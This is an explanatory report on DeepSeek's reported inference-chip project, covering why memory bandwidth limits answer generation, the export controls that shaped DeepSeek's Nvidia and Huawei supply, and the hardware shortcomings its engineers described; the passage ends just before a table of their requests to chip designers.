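# DeepSeek's Project to Build Its Own AI Inference Chip

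## DeepSeek, inference and the chips that run it

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model developer, is designing its own chip, according to three unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s DeepSeek developing its own AI chip, sources say* (7 July 2026). The chip is for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users, and it could make the company less dependent on the Nvidia and Huawei chips it uses now.

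DeepSeek is a private company of about 400 people in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Liang Wenfeng, an engineer who had co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in July 2023 and still runs it. DeepSeek releases its models as open weights, so anyone can download a model's parameters (or weights), the billions of numbers that make it up, and run it on their own machines. Most people outside the field first heard of the company in January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. R1 performed well at a low cost, and its release set off a sharp fall in American technology shares. DeepSeek released a larger series, V4, in April 2026 and a redesigned model, V4.1-Flash, that September.

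Such a model requires two kinds of computation, training and inference. In training, software runs an enormous body of text through the model and gradually adjusts its parameters until it predicts the text well. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in less than two months. It used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 GPUs, the general-purpose parallel processors on which most AI runs. The report estimates the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU per hour and excluding all earlier research and trial runs. During inference, which follows training, the parameters stay fixed and the chips apply them to whatever users send.

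Training a model is a large one-time expense, but inference costs money every time someone asks a question. The inference bill grows with the number of users and the length of the answers, and reasoning models produce long answers. Ma and Patterson of Google write in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) that the cost of inference determines whether a model is economically viable.

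### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages that place different demands on a chip. During prefill, the model reads the user's prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can fetch a block of parameters from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so for a single user the chip has to fetch every parameter it needs again for each token. In Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, decode moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per arithmetic operation as prefill, according to *FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new kind of memory system.

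The KV cache connects the stages. To write a token, the model has to relate it to the earlier ones, using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. The chip stores these lists in the cache and rereads them at every step instead of recomputing them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, explains that this leaves so little arithmetic for each byte fetched that memory becomes the bottleneck. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up some 7 gigabytes. In DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash, the main part of the cache takes 890 bytes per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), or less than a tenth of a gigabyte for the same conversation.

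DeepSeek's recent large models are all mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Most layers of V3 contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks 8 of them for each token. Every token also passes through one additional expert. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion, called the "active" parameters. V4-Pro, the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. This design greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need any of the experts.

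The number format determines how many bytes a parameter occupies. BF16, a common older format, uses 16 bits, or two bytes. FP8 uses one byte and FP4 uses half a byte, with some loss of precision. Each step down halves the space the parameters fill and the time a chip needs to read them. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8. In V4, it used FP4 for the routed experts, which hold most of the parameters.

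Datacentre chips keep all this in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another beside the processor and joined to it by a very wide connection. In a rough comparison by Ma and Patterson, one stack of the newest generation delivers about 1,600 gigabytes per second, while a standard server memory module delivers 51. HBM is expensive, and its price per gigabyte rose by about a third from 2023 to 2025. It has also improved more slowly than the processors it serves. Between 2012 and 2022, Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster by one measure of arithmetic speed, while their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read memory, grew 17-fold.

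### Why memory speed limits the writing of tokens

A short calculation shows how lopsided decode is. Take V3's 37 billion active parameters at one byte each, and a chip with a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. For one token, then:

- reading the parameters: 37 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 4 × 10¹² bytes per second = 9.25 milliseconds
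- doing the arithmetic: 2 × 37 × 10⁹ operations ÷ 10¹⁵ operations per second = 0.074 milliseconds

The arithmetic units are busy less than 1% of the time. Doubling the bandwidth would raise the speed from 108 tokens per second to about 216, while doubling the number of arithmetic units would barely change it.

Real chips show the same pattern. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026), an analysis of how to serve a DeepSeek-style model, lists the H800 with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and a speed of almost 2 × 10¹⁵ FP8 operations per second. At those rates, reading takes 11 milliseconds and arithmetic takes 0.04 milliseconds. The H20, a later Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of the H800's arithmetic speed but slightly more bandwidth, at 4 terabytes per second, so on paper it is faster for this particular job.

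The calculation leaves out the KV cache, which in V3 would add nearly 2 milliseconds per token at the end of that 100,000-token conversation. It also ignores DeepSeek's technique of guessing a further token ahead and checking the guess, which produces more than one token in some passes. And it assumes that the chip reaches its advertised bandwidth, which measurements in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) put in doubt. With one user and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, an Nvidia L4 reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached only 27%. Fixed delays between steps probably matter more in models that small than they would in V3, but 9.25 milliseconds is clearly a best case.

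The largest simplification is treating the model as if it ran on one chip. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, and an H800 holds 80, so the parameters alone need nine chips. In the deployment that DeepSeek's V3 report describes, the smallest unit had 32 GPUs for prefill and 320 for decode. Spreading the model out shortens the reading time, since each chip reads only its own part, but the chips then have to exchange data in every layer, which can limit speed as much as memory does. Zhao and colleagues considered a setup in which each chip holds one expert, handles about 32 tokens at a time and uses a 400-gigabit network link. They calculated that the exchanges alone would limit each user to 67 tokens per second, even if computation took no time.

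### Serving many users at once

Companies that run large models group users' requests into batches, so that the chip reads each parameter once and applies it to every user's next token. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the chip reads hardly more data for 16 users than for one, so each user's share of the reading falls to about a sixteenth.

A mixture-of-experts model gains less from batching, because different users' tokens go to different experts and the chip has to read every expert that any of them needs. If routing spreads tokens evenly over N experts and picks k for each token, a batch of B tokens needs an average of N × (1 − (1 − k/N)ᴮ) experts. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to Qwen3 in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*. Each Qwen3 token uses 8 of 128 experts, so a batch with one token from each of 16 users needs about 82 experts,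 ten times as many as one user's token. For V3, which uses 8 of 256, the formula gives the following.

| Users in the batch | Experts read per layer | Expert reading per user, compared with one user alone | The same in a dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 102 | 80% | 6% |
| 64 | 222 | 43% | 1.6% |
| 256 | 256 | 12.5% | 0.4% |

Sixteen users who share a chip thus save a fifth of the expert reading, whereas in a dense model they would save 94% of the reading. The true saving for V3 is somewhat larger, because the parts that every token passes through, including the shared expert, behave as in a dense model. The benefit comes only with very large batches. On the chip in the calculation above, each parameter has to serve 125 tokens per reading before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Each expert receives one token in 32, so reaching that point takes a batch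 of about 4,000 users.

The decode unit is as large as 320 GPUs mainly so that it can pool enough users to keep the experts busy. Even so, the load is usually no more than 256 tokens per expert, and memory access is the bottleneck, according to DeepSeek's V3 report. That fits Liu's figures for the H800, which put the break-even point at roughly 295. Pooling still raises throughput a great deal. DeepSeek's H800s averaged 1,850 tokens per second each in decode, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). That is about twenty times what the one-user calculation allows for that chip.

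*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the step that reads the KV cache stays limited by memory bandwidth however large the batch, because each user has a separate cache. The caches also take up room, so an operator buys memory for its size as well as its speed. Liu calculates that 16 H20s running a model like DeepSeek's V3.2, with 8,000 tokens of context per user, can hold the caches of about 70 users if every chip keeps a copy of every cache, and about 644 if the operator divides the users among the chips.

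### GPUs, custom chips and the companies that make them

An accelerator is any chip built to do AI computation quickly. A GPU is a general-purpose accelerator. Programmers can use its thousands of small arithmetic units for almost any calculation that splits into many similar parts, and Nvidia can sell the same product to laboratories that train models, companies that serve them and scientists who simulate the weather. A custom chip, often called an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), is an accelerator designed for one company's workload. Google's TPU is the best-known example. OpenAI unveiled its first chip for inference, Jalapeno, in June 2026.

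GPUs suit training and prefill well, but *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes how their matrix-multiplication units often sit idle during decode while still drawing power. A company that knows it will mostly run its own models can design an inference chip with fewer of these units and use the money and electricity for memory instead. Chen (2026), in *Why Chinese AI labs like DeepSeek and Zhipu are looking beyond models*, reports that custom chips offer better performance per dollar and per watt when their designers build them around the owner's software and data centres.

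Engineers disagree about what a chip with less arithmetic capacity should offer instead. Some newer chips add more SRAM, very fast memory on the processor itself, to raise bandwidth. SRAM holds little data, however, and Ma and Patterson recall that Cerebras and Groq both tried to do without external memory and had to add it later. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite for operators smaller than the giant cloud companies. It recommends chips with less arithmetic capacity, more memory and deliberately lower bandwidth, because HBM and the advanced packaging that goes with it are scarce. This design has an obvious appeal for a Chinese company, which American export controls cut off from foreign HBM, though each user would get slower answers.

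A custom chip fits one kind of model, which is a drawback because models change faster than chips. V4.1-Flash came out less than five months after the first V4 models and works differently. It uses 8 billion parameters per token to read a prompt and 16 billion to write, and it keeps about a quarter as much main KV cache per token as V4-Flash. A competitive chip typically takes years to design, so circuits tailored closely to V4 could have been a poor match for its successor before the chip reached production. A sensible design would build in only what DeepSeek expects to keep.

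Producing an accelerator normally takes several companies. The designer decides what the chip does and draws up its circuits. Nvidia is a designer and owns no chip factories. A new designer often hires a partner for the parts it cannot do itself, as OpenAI did with Broadcom. A foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China, then manufactures the processor. A memory maker, usually SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron, supplies the HBM, and a packaging plant mounts the HBM stacks and the processor side by side in one unit. DeepSeek would be the designer, and Reuters reports that it has held talks with chip-design firms, foundries and memory companies.

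## How DeepSeek's chip supply moved from Nvidia to Huawei, 2022 to June 2026

DeepSeek started out on Nvidia GPUs that the hedge fund High-Flyer had bought before the United States restricted their sale and had used to develop trading models. Liang told the Chinese business outlet Waves in May 2023 that High-Flyer's stock had grown from one card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and eventually about 10,000. Few Chinese companies had that many, so DeepSeek could begin training large models without waiting for deliveries.

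### The H800 and the export rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. It scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the values it processes. Exporters needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, for any chip that scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links that run at 600 gigabytes per second.

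Nvidia then designed a chip that met only one of them. The H800 computes as fast as the H100, Nvidia's best GPU at the time, but its links run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Slow links particularly hinder large mixture-of-experts models, and DeepSeek's engineers worked hard to hide the delay.

BIS closed the route in October 2023 by dropping link speed from the test. The H800's speed in FP8 gives it a score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. Nvidia had announced the chip that March, so Chinese companies had roughly seven months to buy it. When DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, it had been unable to order more H800s for over a year.

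In July 2024, Liang told Waves that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money in the short term, because its problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. He had a profitable hedge fund behind him, and DeepSeek was still training models much smaller than the largest American ones, so his remark is better evidence of the company's position at the time than of the cost of competing at the frontier.

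### The H20, the H200 and Nvidia's withdrawal

The 2023 rule also covered weaker chips. For a processor as large as Nvidia's, the lower limit was a score of 2,400, and Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, scored 2,368. BIS had limited arithmetic but not memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 slightly more memory bandwidth than the H800. Chinese companies lost the H800, a good training chip, but the H20 that replaced it suited decode.

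In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. According to Fortune (2025), the government began to issue licences for sales to approved Chinese buyers in July, and in August the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to China if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Nvidia reported no H20 revenue from China for the quarter that ended in July, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that the government had not yet published a regulation to implement the 15% arrangement.

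By then Beijing had objections too, and on 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Large orders never came, and VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call that November puts H20 sales for the quarter at only about $50 million, citing geopolitical issues and stronger competition inside China. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion, as Kress said in *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

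President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, and it scores nearly seven times as high as the H20. Nvidia routed the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200 needed permission from Beijing as well as Washington. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in mid-July that more Chinese companies had obtained access under US licences, but that deliveries remained negligible and both governments were scrutinising the trade. Substantial progress began in August, when Beijing started granting import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under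 case-by-case import licenses*, puts each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. The first recipients were ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, most of the licensed chips had to remain in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

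Despite the opening, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026), and its August results confirm that its outlook assumed none. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, it then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800, H20 and H200. That was a large amount for Chinese buyers who had received almost nothing for a year, but only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter.

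Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. On 17 November, Kress, by then interim chief executive after Jensen Huang's departure, disclosed that the company's forecast again included no such sales. As of December 2026, Nvidia has approval to sell the H200 under licence but sells no Hopper chips to China, and US rules bar it from selling more advanced generations there. Chinese companies also need Beijing's permission for each import. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

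Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, but a new BIS rule, in force since 19 November, restricts that too. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing controls through remote computing in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. A cluster the size of the one that trained V3 would score about 32 million. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,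 with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

Nvidia hardware has not disappeared from China. A Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures, reported in *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion* (2026), found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) built around Nvidia's restricted processors. The total includes planned projects and the cost of buildings and power systems, so it is better evidence of demand than of the number of chips installed. But that demand offers little reassurance to a company planning its supply several years ahead, because since 2022 either Washington or Beijing has cut off, delayed or restricted every Nvidia chip that a Chinese laboratory might have chosen as its standard.

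### The turn to Ascend

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, was the obvious alternative. It launched its first Ascend AI chip in 2018, and by 2025 it was selling the 910C in large systems of connected chips. The 2025 paper on one of these systems, the CloudMatrix384, reports that each 910C produced 1,943 tokens per second in decode when serving R1, slightly more than the 1,850 that DeepSeek averaged per H800. This shows that Huawei had a workable product for inference, but not that the 910C is the better chip, because Huawei's own engineers wrote much of the paper and the two figures come from different conditions.

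Training on Huawei's chips was harder. In August 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips after the authorities encouraged it, but had failed to complete a successful run even with a team of Huawei engineers on hand. The sources blamed unstable operation, slow links between chips and weaker software. They said DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for inference.

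The sources were anonymous and neither company confirmed the story, but it is technically plausible. A training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, and one faulty chip or link can halt them all. In inference, an operator can take a broken machine out of service and send its requests elsewhere. Chips that are good enough for inference may therefore be too unreliable for training, which is one reason a company that wants to leave Nvidia would start with inference.

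DeepSeek also began to prepare its models for Chinese hardware. When it released V3.1, in the same month as the *Financial Times* report, it said it had chosen a variant of the FP8 number format for the next generation of Chinese chips. It went further in April 2026, when it released V4 in a form adapted for Ascend. Reuters reports that Huawei then announced that DeepSeek had used its processors in part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model. That would be real progress from a failed run eight months earlier. But Huawei sells the chips, and "part" could mean anything from most of the main training run to a short final stage. The announcement is not evidence that DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro without Nvidia.

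When it released V4-Pro, DeepSeek told customers that a shortage of high-end computing power limited the model's throughput. It said it expected relief once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in quantity in the second half of the year. But it had to compete for those systems with other Chinese technology groups, whose orders surged after V4 came out, according to Reuters. DeepSeek had added to this demand by making V4 run well on Huawei's chips and giving the model away.

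### The Ascend 950

Huawei announced the 950 series in September 2025, as the first of three new generations due over the following three years. Its two versions correspond closely to the two stages of inference. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and gave it slower, cheaper memory. The 950DT is for decode and training. Tom's Hardware lists 128 gigabytes of memory and 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth for the 950PR, against 144 gigabytes and 4 terabytes per second for the 950DT. Huawei announced the same arithmetic speed for both, 1,000 trillion FP8 operations per second.

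The table compares them with the Nvidia chips. Its last column shows each chip's result in the earlier best-case calculation for V3 with a single user.

| Chip | FP8 operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Reading time per V3 token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 1,979 trillion | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 11 ms |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 trillion | 96 GB | 4 TB/s | 9.3 ms |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 trillion | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 7.7 ms |
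| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 trillion | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 23 ms |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 trillion | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 9.3 ms |

On paper, the 950DT would be a good replacement for the H20, which the US government restricted in April 2025, because it reads memory as fast and has more than three times the arithmetic speed. The 950PR would be a poor replacement because it takes two and a half times as long as the H20 to generate each token.

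Huawei planned to release the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT in late 2026 (Zhang and Jia, 2025, *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China*). If Huawei kept to that plan, DeepSeek launched V4 when it could buy the 950PR, which is designed for reading prompts, but not yet the 950DT, which is designed for writing answers. This probably explains part of the wait for V4-Pro, though DeepSeek blamed only a general shortage.

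These figures also come from Huawei itself, which had yet to ship the chips. Huawei did not disclose who would make the processor or how it would produce the memory, and Tom's Hardware warned that low yields and limited bandwidth could hold the chips back if Huawei relied on Chinese factories. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 delivers roughly half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

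### What Liang told investors in May 2026

The most detailed account of DeepSeek's own supply comes from a leaked transcript. On 20 May 2026 Liang spent nearly four hours talking to investors in the company's first outside funding round, and two months later the transcript spread through Chinese chat groups. Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), which reproduces the text on a Chinese business news site, warns that names and figures may be wrong. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, and an AI system tidied it up without marking who was speaking. Huxiu had not heard the recording, and neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text.

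Some evidence supports it. Li Lei and Wen Menghua (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* in the newspaper *National Business Daily*, report that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for both the meeting and the content. DeepSeek did not answer their questions. Tencent's news arm also published an edited version, Tencent Technology's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*. Tencent had put 10 billion yuan into the funding round.

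The meeting is therefore very likely genuine, but individual numbers are less reliable. The text contains "V3.2 Flash", apparently a mishearing of V4-Flash. In one answer, Liang puts China's lag behind the United States at 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months and two years. Some of this inconsistency comes from Liang thinking aloud, and some may come from the transcription software.

With that caution, the transcript suggests that DeepSeek had very little hardware for a company of its reputation. Liang said it had about 20,000 "H-equivalent" chips, presumably meaning the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 or H800. Most of them had arrived in the previous month or two, according to Ifeng Technology's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations from the meeting. DeepSeek therefore had fewer than 10,000 before the spring. Since V4 came out in April, DeepSeek must have trained it mostly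 on that smaller stock, unless it rented capacity elsewhere.

This is hard to reconcile with a January 2025 estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, which put the GPUs available to DeepSeek and High-Flyer at about 50,000 of the Hopper generation. The gap narrows if many of those were H20s, which would count for little in a total of H100 equivalents, and narrows further if High-Flyer kept some for itself. Still, Liang was telling investors how badly he needed computing power, and a low figure supported that argument.

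It is also unclear which chips had just arrived. They are very unlikely to have been licensed H200s, because deliveries of those to China were still negligible in July. "H-equivalent" is a measure of capacity, so the total may include Huawei chips or Nvidia models already on the Chinese market. Liang still wanted Nvidia chips, and told the investors that he would rather spend the company's money on Nvidia cards than leave it in the bank.

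The transcript gives a figure of 16,000 Huawei Ascend 950 cards, and Huxiu's summary implies that DeepSeek had already secured them. But Liang said the large 950 systems would be available in the third or fourth quarter, so in May many of the 16,000 cards had probably been allocated but not yet installed in a data centre.

Liang said those Huawei systems could fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, which belong to the later Blackwell generation, in performance and price, although Huawei's would cost somewhat more. He also said that it took four Huawei cards to do the work of one Nvidia card, and that Huawei was two years behind. Elsewhere in the transcript, he estimates that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s. This is the same four-to-one ratio, so the number is probably not a transcription error.

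By that ratio, DeepSeek's 16,000 cards would equal 4,000 GB300s. Epoch AI's estimate would put them at about 8,000 H100s. The two results are compatible because a GB300's GPU is about two and a half times as fast as an H100. Either way, the Huawei order was a substantial addition to DeepSeek's stock of 20,000 H-equivalents, but not enough to replace it.

The number of Huawei cards needed to match an Nvidia GPU depends on the task, though. Each GPU in a GB300 system reads memory at 8 terabytes per second, so two 950DTs would match it on bandwidth alone. Liang's figure of four is closer to the difference in arithmetic speed, which matters most in training and prefill. If DeepSeek used its Huawei cards mainly to generate answers, and if they reached their announced bandwidth, it would need considerably fewer than four per GPU.

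The two-year lag somewhat understates how far Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's. Liang was comparing the dates on which complete systems went on sale, and Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei's individual chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Using more chips also takes more electricity, which shortens their useful life. Ifeng Technology quotes Liang as saying that he would write off an Nvidia card over five years but a Huawei card over three at most, because after that the Huawei card would use too much power to be worth running. Given the four-to-one ratio, DeepSeek would have to buy nearly seven Huawei cards to get the same service as from one Nvidia card over its life.

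That is a heavy demand to place on a supplier with limited output, and Liang saw production capacity as the only remaining bottleneck. He expected the industry to accept within a year that software for Chinese chips was no longer a problem, and said DeepSeek was buying the 950 partly to help Huawei reach that point. DeepSeek was working on that software itself, so he had an interest in sounding optimistic about it. Epoch AI's independent estimate of Huawei's output supports his view on capacity.

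Chip supply was still DeepSeek's immediate limit, as it had been in 2024, but money had become the next one. The funding round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), which Liang could not spend as fast as he wanted because cards were scarce and expensive. He told the investors that his purchasing department would have done extremely well if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan that year, according to Tencent Technology. He also said that the entire 50 billion would not pay for training a model the size of the largest American ones.

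Liang said that DeepSeek had built all its computing clusters itself and would go on to build large ones. Li Lei and Wen Menghua quote him as saying that whether it would also design its own chips would depend on how much there was to gain. He said he hoped it would not be necessary, because he would rather buy chips at a reasonable price.

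## What DeepSeek's engineers found GPUs could not do well, 2024 to April 2026

By the time Liang spoke to investors, his engineers had been publishing the shortcomings of the chips they could buy for well over a year. The fullest account is a 2025 paper by Zhao and 14 colleagues, including Liang, written for the International Symposium on Computer Architecture, a leading conference on chip design. They explain how the limits of Nvidia's H800 shaped V3 and suggest changes to future hardware. DeepSeek's reports on V3 and V4 add more measurements and requests.

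### Latent attention

DeepSeek's first large memory saving was in the KV cache. A model uses many attention heads in parallel to compare each token with earlier ones. In the standard design, each head stores its own key and value for every token. V3 has 128 heads per layer, and each key and each value contains 128 numbers, so the standard design would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer.

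DeepSeek introduced an alternative, multi-head latent attention, in V2 in 2024 and kept it in V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, it works as follows:

1. In each layer, the model multiplies its internal representation of a token, a list of 7,168 numbers, by a learned matrix. The result is a "latent" vector of only 512 numbers.
2. The model computes a separate key of 64 numbers that records the token's position. All 128 heads share this key.
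3. The chip caches only these 576 numbers.
4. When a later token refers back to this one, two more learned matrices expand the latent vector into a key and a value for each head. The model then attaches the position key to each head's key.

Training adjusts all these matrices together, so the 512 numbers come to hold what the heads need.

Latent attention stores 576 numbers per token in each of 61 layers. At two bytes per number, that is 70,272 bytes per token, which matches the 70 kilobytes that Zhao and colleagues report. The standard design would need about 4 megabytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens would then fill the memory of five H800s, compared with less than a tenth of one H800's memory under latent attention.

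That comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because most of its competitors had already moved away from the standard design. Many let several heads share one key and value. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which uses that method, needs 328 kilobytes per token, about five times as much as V3, and Llama 3.1 405B needs about seven times as much as V3.

Huxiu's *平头哥花八年走通的路，DeepSeek打算怎么走* (2026) traces the chip project back to V2 and argues that latent attention did not suit the cache design of Nvidia's GPUs. DeepSeek's engineers do not list this problem among the hardware limits in the V3 report or the 2025 paper.

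But latent attention requires more arithmetic for each byte the chip reads. Serving software usually avoids rebuilding the keys and values by folding the expansion matrices into the calculations before and after attention. This gives the same answer, but every head must then process the whole latent vector. For each cached token in a layer, V3 performs about 279,000 operations on 1,152 bytes, or roughly 240 per byte, compared with about one per byte in the standard design.

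An H800 can perform about 295 BF16 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so latent attention uses both its arithmetic and its bandwidth well. An H20 can perform only about 37, so its arithmetic limits the speed of latent attention and much of its bandwidth goes unused. Cutting a chip's arithmetic as far as Nvidia did in the H20 would therefore slow down attention in long conversations.

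### Moving data between chips

When DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 GPUs, sending tokens between experts on different GPUs took about as long as the computation. Its engineers hid most of the delay by doing both at the same time, but this meant the GPUs had to handle the traffic as well as the computation.

An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain its arithmetic units. During training, DeepSeek set aside 20 of them, or 15%, for communication. These 20 took data from the network, forwarded it to other GPUs in the same server, added up the experts' results and converted number formats. Meanwhile, their matrix-multiplication units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, sat idle.

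Link speeds also influenced the model's design. A GPU could send data to others in its server at about 160 gigabytes per second, but to other servers at only about 50. DeepSeek therefore spread each layer's 256 experts over eight servers and restricted each token to experts on at most four of them. Each token crossed the slower network once per server, then traveled over the faster internal links to the GPUs holding its experts. DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit in V4.

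Huxiu describes the 20 multiprocessors as a wasted sixth of the H800's computing power. That is roughly right for training but matters much less for an inference chip. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek's online service sends expert traffic directly through the network cards and leaves the multiprocessors free to compute.

The service had a different problem, which was competing traffic on the PCIe connection, the standard link between a server's processor and its GPUs. Operators often keep part of the KV cache in the server's ordinary memory and copy it to the GPU when a user returns. These copies can saturate the connection, and if expert traffic needs it at the same time, users wait longer for their answers.

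### Rounding errors in FP8

While training V3, DeepSeek found that the H800 was not accurate enough in FP8. Multiplying two matrices means adding up thousands of products. The H800's tensor cores keep only about 14 bits of the running total, much less precision than the 32-bit format engineers normally use. When DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices with 4,096 products in each sum, the largest error was nearly 2%.

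Outliers cause a second problem. The FP8 variant in V3 cannot represent anything above 448, so software divides the numbers by a scale to make them fit. If a whole matrix shares one scale, a single very large value can require a scale so large that the small values round to zero. DeepSeek instead gave a separate scale to every 128 activations (the intermediate values that pass through the model) and to every block of 128 by 128 parameters.

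The H800's tensor cores could not apply so many scales. DeepSeek solved both problems with one workaround. After every 128 products, the GPU copies the partial sum from the tensor cores to its general-purpose cores, multiplies it by the scales and adds it to a 32-bit total. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a BF16 version's. The method was accurate enough to train V3, but the copying made the calculation less efficient.

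### LogFMT

DeepSeek's engineers also tried to shrink the data that chips send one another. V3 sends tokens to the experts in FP8 but returns the results in BF16, because that stage needs more precision. They developed a format called LogFMT, hoping to shrink the returned results as well.

LogFMT works on 128 numbers at a time. It takes the logarithm of each number's size, finds the smallest and largest, and divides the range into equal steps. It then stores each number as a sign and a position on this scale. The 8-bit version has 126 steps. If the largest of the 128 numbers is a thousand times the smallest, each step is an increase of about 6%. Neighbouring values in V3's FP8 variant are usually 7% to 12.5% apart, so LogFMT can represent such a group more precisely in the same space.

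In tests on dense models of about 7 billion parameters, the 8-bit version of LogFMT gave better training accuracy than either standard FP8 format, and a 10-bit version came close to BF16. But tensor cores cannot calculate with LogFMT, so the GPU has to convert the numbers before it sends them and again when they arrive. GPUs are slow at logarithms and exponentials, and the conversion could add 50% to 100% overhead to communication. DeepSeek decided not to use the format.

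LogFMT is the clearest case of DeepSeek giving up an idea because the hardware did not support it. The evidence that the format would have improved V3 is weaker, because the engineers only simulated the return stage in dense models.

### What they asked chip designers for

Zhao and colleagues turned these experiences into requests. The table lists the main ones.

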